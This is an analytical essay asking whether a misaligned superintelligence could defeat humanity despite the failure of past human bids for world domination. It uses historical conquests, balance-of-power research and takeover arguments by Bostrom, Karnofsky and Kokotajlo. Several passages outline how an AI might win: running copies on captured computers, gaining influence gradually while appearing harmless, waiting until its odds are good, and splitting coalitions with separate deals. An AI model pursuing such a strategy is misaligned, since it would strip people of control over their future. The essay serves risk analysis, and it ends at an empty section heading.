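# Could a misaligned superintelligence defeat humanity, when every human bid for world domination has failed?

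## What does the objection say, and what would count as defeat?

Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) think that a future AI system could take control of the world from humans and keep it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. For an AI to take over, it would have to end up with aims that conflict with human ones and be able to get its way when people resisted.

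A common objection is that a misaligned superintelligence would be unable to defeat humanity, whatever its aims. Its proponents point out that many rulers have tried to dominate the world they knew, and none has ended up ruling all of it. The people who came closest were seldom the most intelligent of their time. Humanity also now numbers more than eight billion, lives on every continent, and has survived every plague, war and famine so far.

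That is really three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

### The three claims at their strongest

The objection is stronger when it explains why would-be world conquerors failed. A list of failures alone proves little, since every kind of event has a first occurrence. One explanation is that a power large enough to threaten everyone gives everyone a reason to join a balancing coalition, an alliance of weaker parties that aims to stop the strongest from dominating them. A conqueror also has to hold territory through deputies who have their own ambitions, and he eventually dies. If causes like these stopped rulers with very different armies and technologies, they seem more like lasting features of the world than the bad luck of particular men, and an AI would then face them too.

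If we take the failed bids as the reference class, meaning the set of past cases treated as comparable to the new one, Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next bid succeeds. The estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past bids and s is the number that succeeded. If, for illustration, there were twenty bids and none succeeded, the chance would be 1/22, or about 5%. That is not very reassuring when the loss would be permanent. The rule also assumes that the next bid resembles the earlier ones, and the two sides disagree about whether an AI's bid would be comparable to Napoleon's.

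The tally also leaves out those who might have made a bid but didn't. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world with its bombs. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that keep humans from exploiting such a lead, such as reluctance to stake everything on an even bet, would not restrain an artificial system. So the record may partly reflect human caution rather than the difficulty of the task.

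In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports the claim about cleverness by arguing that power rests largely on authority and trust, which other people grant or withhold. A brilliant plan that needs a thousand people can't be carried out until they agree to help. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* makes a related complaint that stories of AI takeover show purified intelligence dominating without constraint and manipulating humans into doing its bidding.

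The computer scientist Ernest Davis extends the objection to other animals in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book. Bostrom credits humanity's dominance to a fairly small gain in brain size and complexity over other animals. Davis replies that much larger gains earlier in evolution brought no such power. Bostrom also expects a supercomputer to compare to us as a man compares to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant compared to a mouse. The elephant is presumably much smarter, but it has no control over whether mice exist.

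The strong version of the argument from numbers and hardiness is that an enemy might kill a great many people but could not kill everyone, because some would be remote, immune or forewarned. Holden Karnofsky grants a good part of this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes that argues for the opposite conclusion. He thinks civilization is fairly robust, since it came through two world wars and a century of upheaval without seeming to come close to collapse. He also reasons that natural events that could end it must be rare, because it has lasted for thousands of years.

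### What would count as defeat

Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that we are all "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He explicitly excludes milder harms, such as an AI that subtly manipulates people or makes them less informed. His definition should also require permanence, since countries that lose a war often recover. Defeat then means that humans permanently lose control of their future, whether the AI kills, confines or rules them. Takeover is the process by which AI systems gain that control against human wishes.

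Extinction, the death of every human, is one form that defeat could take, or a later consequence of it, and is harder to bring about than defeat. Writers on the subject often treat the two as one, sometimes for good reasons. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) groups catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions or billions with extinction, because war, broken infrastructure or ecological collapse might then kill the survivors. But judging the objection requires separating defeat from extinction, because humanity could lose without going extinct, for example if ten million people lived on under guard with no prospect of release.

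A contender who is sure to win has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage is relative to its time, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from every later attack as well. An AI that wiped out both humanity and itself would have defeated humanity without ever having held such an advantage, so showing that no AI could dominate the world would not show that none could defeat us.

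### Ability without motive

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Whether future systems will be misaligned is a large, separate dispute, which Karnofsky sets aside. He asks the reader to suppose that, for some odd reason, people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and then asks what would happen. The origin of the motive matters much less if humanity would win anyway. But if humanity would lose, he thinks the reader should be worried already, because few things in the world could end civilization if they tried.

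We can ask how well a system would steer events without first settling what outcome it would want, because skill and aim can vary independently. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards some outcome. Good predictors tend to converge because there is only one reality to predict, but good steerers can aim for different outcomes. Two equally able generals, for example, may be on opposite sides of a war.

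In symbols, the chance of defeat by such an AI is a product:

P(defeat) = P(someone builds it) × P(it tries, if built) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

The historical objection concerns the last term, but the terms are not quite independent, because a system that plans well would tend not to try while it expected to lose. Karnofsky compares this to a revolt, whose members mostly wait to attack until they see a real chance of winning together.

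His thought experiment assumes that the AIs have a motive and also that they coordinate with one another, which is at least partly a question of ability. Kraus (2025), reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that by the time a superintelligence exists there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help to stop it. It seems fair to grant the hostile aim for the sake of argument but to require reasons for expecting the coordination.

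### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Much of the disagreement over whether cleverness brings power comes from how people define "intelligence". One common definition is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of situations. By that definition, as Patel remarks, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A superintelligence would also be powerful by definition, and no study of physicists or prime ministers could show otherwise. The only remaining question would be whether anyone can build such a system, and a machine's progress in mathematics does not by itself show that it is getting better at achieving its goals.

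The other common meaning of "intelligence" is skill at abstract problems, such as those in exams. Whether intelligence in this sense leads to power is an open question, and anyone who claims that it does has to show it. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* gives a reason to separate intelligence from the ability to achieve goals. An agent that loses its legs can achieve fewer of its goals, but it would be strange to conclude that it has become less intelligent.

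Yudkowsky and Soares reject both the narrow meaning of intelligence and the criticism that rests on it. In *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they agree that nerds do not run the world. But by intelligence they mean whatever separates humans from mice, and that includes charisma, which is as much a product of the brain as engineering talent is. Bostrom (2009) had used the word in much the same way years earlier. His short essay *Superintelligence*, which shares its title with his later book, counts creativity, social intuition and wisdom alongside book-smarts.

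This answer is reasonable, but it can slip back into the definition that makes success automatic. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a truly intelligent character as one who does powerful cognitive work and also tends to succeed. The chess example on the same page is more helpful because it separates skill from resources. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, could give most players a rook and still beat them. His skill makes up for the missing material, and the size of the handicap he can overcome measures how much better he is. But skill can't make up for every shortage of material, since nobody can checkmate with only a king.

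The most useful definitions for testing the objection follow the chess example. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, predict and plan, including problems that involve other people. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, whether through office, money, followers, weapons or skill. A politician who wins office through his feel for a crowd has used intelligence to gain power. Under these definitions, how much power a given amount of intelligence can bring is a factual question.

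Definitions of superintelligence need the same care, because several of them already assume an answer to whether it could defeat humanity. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom compares it with individuals, defining it as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that real-world groups of humans cannot compete with it in any domain that matters in practice. Nielsen's definition includes the ability to act in the physical world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the "superpowers" in Bostrom's later book count as super only if they substantially exceed what the rest of global civilization can do together.

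Superintelligence here means an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Defining it as something humanity cannot compete with would settle the question in advance. Outdoing every individual person is much easier than outdoing all of them combined, with their factories and armies, so the argument for AI takeover has to show how a superintelligence could do the latter.

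### Two replies, and what would decide between them and the objection

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares all reply that a superintelligence would differ from a very clever person. It could think faster, and it could make copies of itself that start out knowing everything the original knew. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarizes Bostrom's idea that it might also be a "quality" superintelligence, able to do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. If that is right, we can learn little from comparing Einstein with Stalin beyond how members of one species differ.

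Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares liken the resulting war to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The modern army would win because of its weapons, which came from two centuries of industry and experiment by millions of people. Its soldiers need not be any cleverer than the cavalrymen. The comparison shows what better technology can do once somebody has it, but Kraus thinks it is unclear whether an AI could get such technology quickly.

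Karnofsky's own reply doesn't require superintelligence, only AIs about as able as skilled people. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, and the copies could earn money to pay for more. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the Internet. Because this reply relies on numbers and resources, it holds even if individual brilliance has nothing to do with power. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to agree that less than superintelligence might be enough, calling it "plausibly overkill" in If Anyone Builds It. The weak points of Karnofsky's reply are that the copies need hardware that people own and can switch off, and that they have to act together.

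Why would-be world rulers failed matters more than how many failed. The record applies fairly well to AI if they fell mainly to coalitions that formed in time, or to their dependence on people who could refuse to obey, but poorly if they fell to old age, slow messages and quarrelling heirs. Cases in which small forces overcame much larger societies would also count against the objection, provided that an AI could have the advantage that let them win.

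The objection's claim about cleverness is stronger if broad mental ability, including social skill, does little to explain who gains power, and if hard thinking soon stops helping without experiments, money and helpers. It is weaker if greater ability keeps bringing more power right up to the top of the human range, or if AI systems can learn the skills that do win power. A weak link between ability and power among humans would not be conclusive, because people differ over a fairly narrow range. Height may be a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall, but that doesn't mean a team of toddlers could compete with them. The narrow human range is also a reason not to predict confidently that power would keep rising with intelligence far beyond it.

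The claim that humans are too many and too hardy is the easiest to misapply. Evidence that some people would survive any attack supports it, and a credible way of reaching even scattered survivors would refute it, but both findings concern extinction. For defeat in the wider sense, it matters more whether a few people have managed to rule very many, and whether survivors could ever take back what they had lost. Proof that humanity cannot be exterminated would therefore seriously weaken the thesis that everyone dies, but would barely affect the claim that humanity could be "forcibly contained".

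## Why did past bids for world domination fail?

The rulers who came closest to dominating the world failed in different ways. Napoleon lost to a coalition of states, and Hitler lost to one he did much to create himself. The Mongol empire broke up mainly because its ruling family quarrelled. Only some of these causes would also hold back an AI.

### How far three bids got

Napoleon wanted France to dominate Europe and break Britain's hold on trade. Between 1805 and 1809 he defeated three coalitions in a row, and by 1810 most of the Continent consisted of French territory, client states and reluctant allies. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, which compares early modern Europe with ancient China, argues that France was by then on the verge of bringing all of Europe under one ruler. In 1812 Napoleon invaded Russia with about 600,000 men, half of them from his allies, and lost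 most of the army. Prussia and Austria then changed sides, and British money helped draw other allies away from him.

The coalition's plan for 1813 was designed to get around Napoleon's talent as a general, since he could command in only one place at a time. Its commanders agreed to fall back when Napoleon himself approached and to attack his marshals instead. In August and September they beat Oudinot, Macdonald, Vandamme and Ney in separate battles, while Napoleon won the one large battle he fought in person, at Dresden. In October they combined against him at Leipzig with far greater numbers. By early 1814 he was still an exceptional general, but he was defending France with about 70,000 men against nearly 400,000.

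Hitler wanted a German empire that reached deep into the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about whether he also meant to rule the world or expected a later generation to fight the United States for it. By the autumn of 1942 Germany and its allies held most of Europe, from the Atlantic coast of France to the Volga. Other states had been slow to unite against Hitler. Britain and France let him take Czechoslovakia apart before they went to war over Poland, and the Soviet Union signed a pact with him in 1939 and sold him grain and oil until he invaded it in June 1941. That December, with his armies stalled outside Moscow, he declared war on the United States. The coalition that defeated him was far stronger than Germany, but its two largest members entered the war against him only after he attacked one and declared war on the other.

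The Mongols made the most explicit claim to the whole world. In 1246 the Great Khan Güyük wrote to Pope Innocent IV and ordered him to come and submit in person. By 1279 Mongol rulers held lands from Korea to eastern Europe, the largest continuous land empire in history. No grand alliance stopped them. Their armies left Hungary in 1242, a few months after the Great Khan Ögedei died, although some historians attribute the withdrawal more to poor pasture and stone castles. After another Great Khan, Möngke, died in 1259, most of the Mongol army in Syria withdrew, and the Mamluk rulers of Egypt beat the rest. Two of Möngke's brothers then fought a civil war over the throne. The Mongol rulers of Persia and of the Russian steppe also went to war with each other, and the steppe rulers allied with Egypt. Two invasions of Japan also failed, and storms wrecked many of the ships.

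### Which causes would hold back an AI?

Death and disputed succession are the easiest causes of failure to rule out for an AI. An AI does not grow old, and anyone who holds a copy of a trained model can start it again. It might have a different succession problem if it needed to build a more capable successor and could not be sure the successor would share its aims. Unlike a dying khan, though, it could postpone that decision.

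Distance would limit an AI less than it limited armies. A state's power declines as it acts farther from home, which international relations scholars call the "loss-of-strength gradient". The German army that invaded the Soviet Union relied on hundreds of thousands of horses, and its supplies ran short as the front moved east. Software can cross the world in under a second at almost no cost, but an AI would still depend on electricity, chips and data centres, and on machines or people to do its physical work. If its opponents controlled the buildings that housed its hardware, they could cut off its power.

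Conquest can also make further conquest easier. Qin, the kingdom that unified China in 221 BC, started with nearby territory and used each gain as a base for the next campaign. This largely spared it the growing burdens of expansion that ruin many conquerors. An AI that captured computers could immediately run more copies of itself on them, so its gains might compound even faster, as long as the owners did not notice and switch the machines off.

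Dependence on other people hurt Napoleon badly, and it had crippled earlier European bids too. Hui describes how the French kings and the Habsburg dynasty hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices, because this was easier than building an administration that could tax and conscript their own subjects. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied, lenders took over future tax revenue, and officials who had bought their posts kept much of the money they collected. France and the Habsburgs often won battles but could rarely hold their gains.

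Copies of one AI model might not need pay or have rival ambitions. The 1813 plan of avoiding Napoleon and attacking his marshals would also do little good against copies that were all equally able. It is uncertain whether the copies would keep to a common plan. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations and repair its machines would also be vulnerable, much as the Habsburgs were, because those people could refuse to work.

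Until the nineteenth century nobody had the means to govern the whole globe. Orders from the Mongol court could take weeks or months to arrive, so distant commanders had to decide most things for themselves. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) argues that empires become larger and more stable when their rulers improve administration, communication and transport. Modern communications have removed much of this limit for both human rulers and AI.

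Well-organised states may even be easier to take over. Qin could turn the kingdoms it defeated into provinces because they already had fairly orderly administrations, while the states Napoleon conquered were much less orderly. Most countries today are more like the kingdoms Qin defeated. It is still hard to rule people who reject their rulers, and Kaufman and colleagues point out that attachment to a local identity makes rebellion more likely. That difficulty would matter much more to an AI that needed human workers than to one that only needed people out of its way.

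Coalitions are harder to judge. They form in response to the threat itself, so an AI could not avoid them merely by being immortal or fast. How reassuring this is depends on whether coalitions usually work.

### Do coalitions reliably stop the strongest?

Many scholars of international relations have believed that states tend to restore the balance of power whenever something upsets it. Kenneth Waltz, whose 1979 book *Theory of International Politics* shaped the modern form of the idea, argued that states will tend to do this if they want to survive. But scholars developed the theory to explain modern Europe, so European history cannot show that it holds everywhere.

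*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore examines other times and places. The nine researchers behind it also wrote the chapters of Kaufman and colleagues' book, whose eight case studies cover the ancient Middle East under Assyria, the Greek city-states and Persia, the Mediterranean at the time of Rome's rise, Rome's own constitution and expansion, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

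If the theory were right, most systems of states would have two or more great powers most of the time, and domination by one would be unstable. A state that threatened to dominate would drive the others to form alliances, build up their own strength and copy its methods. Its neighbours and the stronger states would be most likely to resist. The researchers counted an action as balancing only if it targeted the state that might dominate the whole system. They treated joining the strongest power to fight a local rival as the opposite of balancing.

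Kaufman and colleagues write that in their cases "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Hegemony here means that one state effectively controls the foreign policy of others. The outcomes alone would have refuted the theory, but the researchers also asked whether states had at least tried to balance and been overwhelmed.

There are several explanations for why balancing against a conqueror fails. Stopping a conqueror benefits every threatened state, including those that do nothing, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to the others. Some join the likely winner for a share of the spoils. States often can't tell which rival is the real danger, and weakening one may clear the way for another. Copying a conqueror's reforms tends to hurt powerful people at home, who resist them. A clever conqueror can make all of these problems worse by offering states separate deals.

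Other scholars have accepted at least part of this criticism. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Daniel Nexon concludes from four books on the theory that its stronger versions cannot survive. He thinks there is a case for keeping a weak version, in which states feel pressure to balance but a balance may not result.

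The eight cases are not a random sample, and hegemony over a region is much less than the permanent defeat of humanity. A defender of the theory could also say that today's states resemble those of modern Europe more than they resemble Assyria and its neighbours. But Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who observed that powers from outside the centre of Europe, most notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly intervened to restore the balance of power there. If a contender threatened the whole world, no outside power would be left to intervene.

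### How Qin and Rome succeeded

For about three centuries the states of ancient China behaved much as Waltz would expect. One state after another tried to dominate the others, and each fell to an alliance, overexpansion or trouble at home. Qin, on the western edge, was one of the weaker powers. From 356 BC it rebuilt its government, replacing nobles with officials chosen on merit and setting up an administration that reached individual households. It gave land to registered men, taxed them heavily and conscripted them into its armies.

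Hui counts 51 wars involving great powers that Qin started between then and 221 BC, of which it won 47. Other states formed alliances against it only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it, but not decisively.

Uniting against Qin was a well-known strategy with its own name. But the six states that Qin eventually conquered also wanted land from one another, and 27 of the 95 great-power wars of the period involved fighting among them. Qin often attacked states that were already busy with another war. It also looked like only one of several threats until 284 BC, when an alliance crushed Qi, which had been the leading power. By the time Qin stood out as the main danger, most of the other states were too weak to catch up.

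Qin also used deceit. In 312 BC Chu and Qi were allies, and both were stronger than Qin. Qin's king offered Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) if it would abandon Qi. Chu agreed, but Qin gave it only six li. Chu then attacked Qin in anger and lost badly, and Qi did not help. In 247 BC an alliance under a single general from the state of Wei drove Qin's army back. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. The last six kingdoms fell between 230 and 221 BC, each fighting alone.

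To explain why Qin succeeded and Napoleon failed, Hui puts more weight on how they raised their armies and treated their enemies than on whether China was easier to conquer than Europe. China also had large rivers and mountain ranges, and it would be odd if ancient hand weapons had favoured the attacker more than artillery did. Qin invaded Chu with 600,000 men, all from its own population. Napoleon relied on allies for half of an army of the same size, although France alone may have had more people than all the Chinese states together. Because he wanted defeated states as allies, he also left them able to rebuild their armies, whereas Qin killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that their states could not recover.

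Scholars disagree about whether Napoleon fell to a coalition or to overexpansion. Some say overexpansion, since he need not have invaded Russia. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule everybody must eventually attack neutrals and allies. His success then depends on whether he can arrange to attack them when they are weak and divided.

Rome benefited from similar divisions. It defeated Carthage in 201 BC, and around the same time Pergamon and Rhodes asked for its help against the king of Macedon. To resist the nearest danger, they brought in a stronger power, which controlled the whole Mediterranean by 30 BC. (Spanish conquistadors later benefited in much the same way from the enemies of the Aztecs.) Kaufman and colleagues treat the Roman Empire as the standard example of one state dominating an entire international system, though it still faced the Parthian Empire in the east and the larger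 German tribes in the north.

Rebellions broke out soon after the First Emperor of Qin died, and his dynasty collapsed in 206 BC. But the Han dynasty rebuilt the unified empire, partly using the administration Qin had left behind. The kingdoms that Qin had conquered regained their independence only briefly.

The timing of resistance matters a great deal. According to Stuenkel's (2015) review of their work on American power, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth claim that the usual constraints on a leading state largely stop working once power is concentrated enough. Qin seems to have passed that point by about 257 BC, when it held half the territory in the system and was stronger on paper than its six rivals combined. But the alliance of 247 BC still beat it, so a coalition weaker on paper may have a chance if it is well led and stays together.

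A coalition against a misaligned AI would have to see the danger in time and stay united when the AI offered some members a better deal. People would have an advantage over Qin's neighbours if they could agree that the AI threatened all of them. Other AI systems might also be able to help. Napoleon's France alarmed its neighbours because its methods were so new, whereas Qin rose slowly and could claim for years that it only wanted to regain its former position. An AI that gained influence gradually while appearing to be one useful system among many would be harder to unite against than one that attacked openly.

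### Large leads that nobody used for conquest

The American nuclear monopoly lasted until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Some people wanted the United States to press its advantage harder. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused to accept international control.

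The United States might not have been able to rule the world with its nuclear monopoly even if it had tried. The monopoly was a large lead in one weapon, and probably fell short of the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom describes. For the first year or two, the United States had only a handful of bombs, and slow aircraft would have had to carry them a long way over hostile territory. It was also sending most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet army might have been able to overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. Destroying several Soviet cities would not have given the United States control of the Soviet Union.

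But American leaders never tested this, and they had reasons for holding back besides military weakness. They did not want to govern the Soviet Union, and their voters and allies were tired of war. So the absence of an American world empire is weak evidence of how much the bomb could have achieved for a ruler, or an AI, that badly wanted one.

The United States had a broader lead after the Cold War. Monteiro notes in *Unrest Assured* that its spending on military research and development alone was 80 percent of the entire defence spending of China, its most obvious future competitor. The United States fought several wars in those years but did not try to conquer the other great powers. By then Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it is hard to tell in this case too whether the United States lacked the ability or the motive.

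A list of failed conquerors leaves out leaders who held back like this, but it includes rulers who gambled despite poor odds. Hitler attacked the Soviet Union while still at war with Britain, when a more patient ruler might have waited. If an AI waited until its chances were good, as the previous section suggested it might, its bid would probably be more dangerous than the average past bid. But it might also wait forever, or until people discovered its plans.

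### What odds does the record suggest?

Suppose we count ten serious attempts to rule the world, none of which succeeded. Laplace's rule then gives the next attempt a 1/12 chance of success, or about 8%. Suppose instead that we count attempts to dominate a region, as Rome and Qin did, and that four out of ten succeeded. The rule then gives 5/12, or about 42%. Both counts are illustrative, since no agreed list of bids exists. Anyone compiling one would have to decide, for example, whether the Mongols failed because they did not take the world or succeeded because they took so much of Asia.

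The two answers differ so much because the first is about ruling everyone and the second is about dominating one's own part of the world. The formula cannot settle which is the better guide to AI. Someone worried about AI might say the regional cases are, since modern communications have made the whole world into one region. Someone who doubts the danger could reply that eight billion people with nuclear weapons and modern states are much harder to subdue than the ancient Mediterranean.

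The rule assumes that every bid has the same unknown chance of success, like repeated tosses of one bent coin, and that before any bids are observed, every possible value of that chance is equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Since no real bid has succeeded, the whole 8% comes from the imaginary success. A common alternative adds half a success and half a failure, which would give about 5%. Neither estimate would carry over to a very different sort of bidder, which would have its own chance of success.

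If somebody ruled the world for good, there would also be no later independent bids to count. Anyone who looks at the record before that happens will find only failures, whether success is nearly impossible or merely has not happened yet.

Hui names five states in ancient China that sought domination before Qin, one of them in two different periods. All six attempts had failed by the end of 284 BC, the last because an opposing alliance worked as intended. Laplace's rule would then have given the next attempt a 1/8 chance of success, or about 12%. Qin completed its conquest 63 years later. One success does not prove that estimate wrong, but it does show that six failures had not made domination impossible.

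Despite this selection effect, the long series of failures is evidence that world conquest is hard. A lasting success would have ended the series, so every bid before the latest must have failed to achieve one. But if conquest had been easy, somebody would probably have managed it early on, and the series would have been short. People living under a world emperor could still have recorded his success. By contrast, extinction would leave nobody to record it. Any living observer must find a perfect record of survival, so that record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

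If each of ten bids for world domination had an even chance of success, all ten would fail only about once in a thousand times. If each had a 20% chance, all ten would fail about 11% of the time, and with a 5% chance, about 60% of the time. Ten failures would therefore be strong evidence that human rulers had much worse than even odds, but we could not infer from them with any confidence whether the chance of success was nearer 20% or 5%.

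## When have small forces conquered much larger societies?

Napoleon and the kings of Qin commanded hundreds of thousands of soldiers. A misaligned AI might start with far less, so a closer comparison may be with men who conquered large societies with a few hundred followers. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) of the research group AI Impacts uses three such men to argue that an AI could take over without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Yudkowsky and Soares also use the Spanish arrival in Mexico in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they argue that an opponent with much better technology can win by means the other side could not have anticipated.

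### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in the spring of 1519 with 500 or 600 men, fewer than twenty horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including perhaps 200,000 in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés talked his way into the city, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and gave orders through him. The governor of Cuba, whom Cortés had disobeyed, then sent Pánfilo de Narváez with about twice as many men as Cortés had to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, beat them in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors.

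While Cortés was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado killed many Aztec nobles, and Tenochtitlan revolted. The Spaniards fled on 30 June 1520. They lost hundreds of men, according to National Geographic's *Guns, germs, and horses brought Cortés victory over the mighty Aztec empire* (2016), and some drowned under the weight of the treasure they were carrying. Cortés returned the next May with about 1,000 Spaniards, thirteen boats and a huge native army. The city fell in August 1521, a little over two years after he landed.

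Francisco Pizarro marched against the Inca empire in 1532 with only 168 soldiers. The empire had perhaps ten million people and was just coming out of a civil war between two brothers. The winner, Atahualpa, was camped near the town of Cajamarca with tens of thousands of troops. He agreed to meet Pizarro and brought several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards ambushed them and seized Atahualpa, and his army held back, perhaps fearing that the Spaniards would kill him. Pizarro used him to control the empire for months, then executed him, and entered the capital, Cuzco, a year after the ambush. In 1536 Manco Inca, the Spaniards' puppet emperor, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

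The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque wanted ports rather than an empire on land. In 1506 he helped his king plan to seize the harbours that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. With forces of roughly that size, he took Goa from the sultanate of Bijapur in 1510 and Malacca, a city-state with a much larger army, in 1511. Some of his opponents had more cannons, but Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better. Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, until 1515, so Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that he had completed the plan by 1513.

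Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with only a modest lead in technology and in what he calls "strategic and diplomatic cunning". He doubts that technology alone was enough. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably would not have taken over Mexico. He also thinks it unlikely that one corner of Europe produced so many military geniuses at once. He guesses that the Europeans had practice, because Portugal had been seizing African ports for about a century and Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he reports later learning that Pizarro had questioned Cortés in person, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

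An AI would have no experience of conquest, but Kokotajlo thinks that greater intelligence might make up for that. He adds that it might not need new physical technology, only better software for things like drones, cyberattacks and propaganda. He based the essay on Wikipedia articles, and he warns that he is not a historian, that he had not investigated the cases in detail and that they prove nothing about AI.

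### Who did the conquering?

Historians now give the Spaniards a smaller part in these wars. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* argues that native and black allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. Restall can overstate his case, and Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* says some of his myths are straw men that few modern readers believe. But other historians share his view of the allies. Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024) reviews eight books on the subject and calls it misleading even to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires.

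Kokotajlo's own figures support the historians on this point. If the Aztec empire had five million people, they outnumbered Cortés's first 500 men by 10,000 to one. But Kokotajlo also reports that Cortés had 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors at the final siege, against 80,000 to 300,000 on the Aztec side. Even on the figures least favourable to Cortés, the Aztecs outnumbered his army by less than four to one. Spaniards made up about 1% of his army.

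Most of the warriors came from peoples with their own reasons to fight. The most important ally was Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521*, Cortés first approached it with 300 Spanish soldiers, 40 to 50 Totonac allies and 200 porters. The Tlaxcalans ambushed him and attacked repeatedly over the following days. They might well have destroyed him, but their leaders decided he would be more useful as an ally. The Tlaxcalans also sheltered his beaten army after it fled Tenochtitlan in 1520, when they could have finished it off.

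Yet Spain went on to rule its allies too, and broke treaties it had made with them. The newer history weakens the claim that a few hundred men could beat an empire in battle, but it still seems true that a small party can join a conflict between much larger ones and end up in control.

Spanish control also took much longer to establish than the famous dates suggest. Restall calls the belief that the conquest was soon over the "myth of completion". The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala first joined the Spaniards and later rose against them twice. Kokotajlo answers that the important date is when the conquered lose any realistic chance of driving the invaders out, which may come long before the invaders control every village. That seems right, and the same date matters for defeat by an AI.

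The Spanish lead in technology may not have been modest. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend finds little evidence that the Aztecs ever seriously took the Spaniards for gods. She thinks they quickly saw that the real problem was technology, and that the Spanish advantage was large enough to ensure victory. She counts ships, navigation and printing presses as well as horses, steel and gunpowder. People in Europe and Asia had used iron and cavalry for well over two thousand years, and the Aztecs had neither. But *Making Historical Arguments*, part of a Macmillan history textbook, says that weapons only partly offset the Aztecs' numbers. If Townsend is right, Mexico and Peru show what a large lead can do, and only Albuquerque's victories suggest that a modest one may be enough.

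The Aztecs came to understand cavalry, cannons and night attacks, but mostly by losing battles. The historian R. Alan Covey, whose book Dyck reviews, gives examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The Spaniards still won because they seized rulers and capitals during the few years their opponents needed to copy their advantages.

The conquerors received reinforcements and supplies, although Kokotajlo says they managed more or less without support from home. Neither crown sent a large army, but Narváez's men became a large part of Cortés's force, and ships brought him more soldiers, horses and powder before the siege. Other Spanish colonies sent help to Pizarro's men during Manco's rebellion, and fleets left Lisbon for India every year. If Cortés had died in 1520, somebody else would probably have tried again. Weapons and Warfare suggests that an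 Aztec victory would probably have delayed a Spanish conquest rather than prevented it.

### Would the Spaniards have won without disease?

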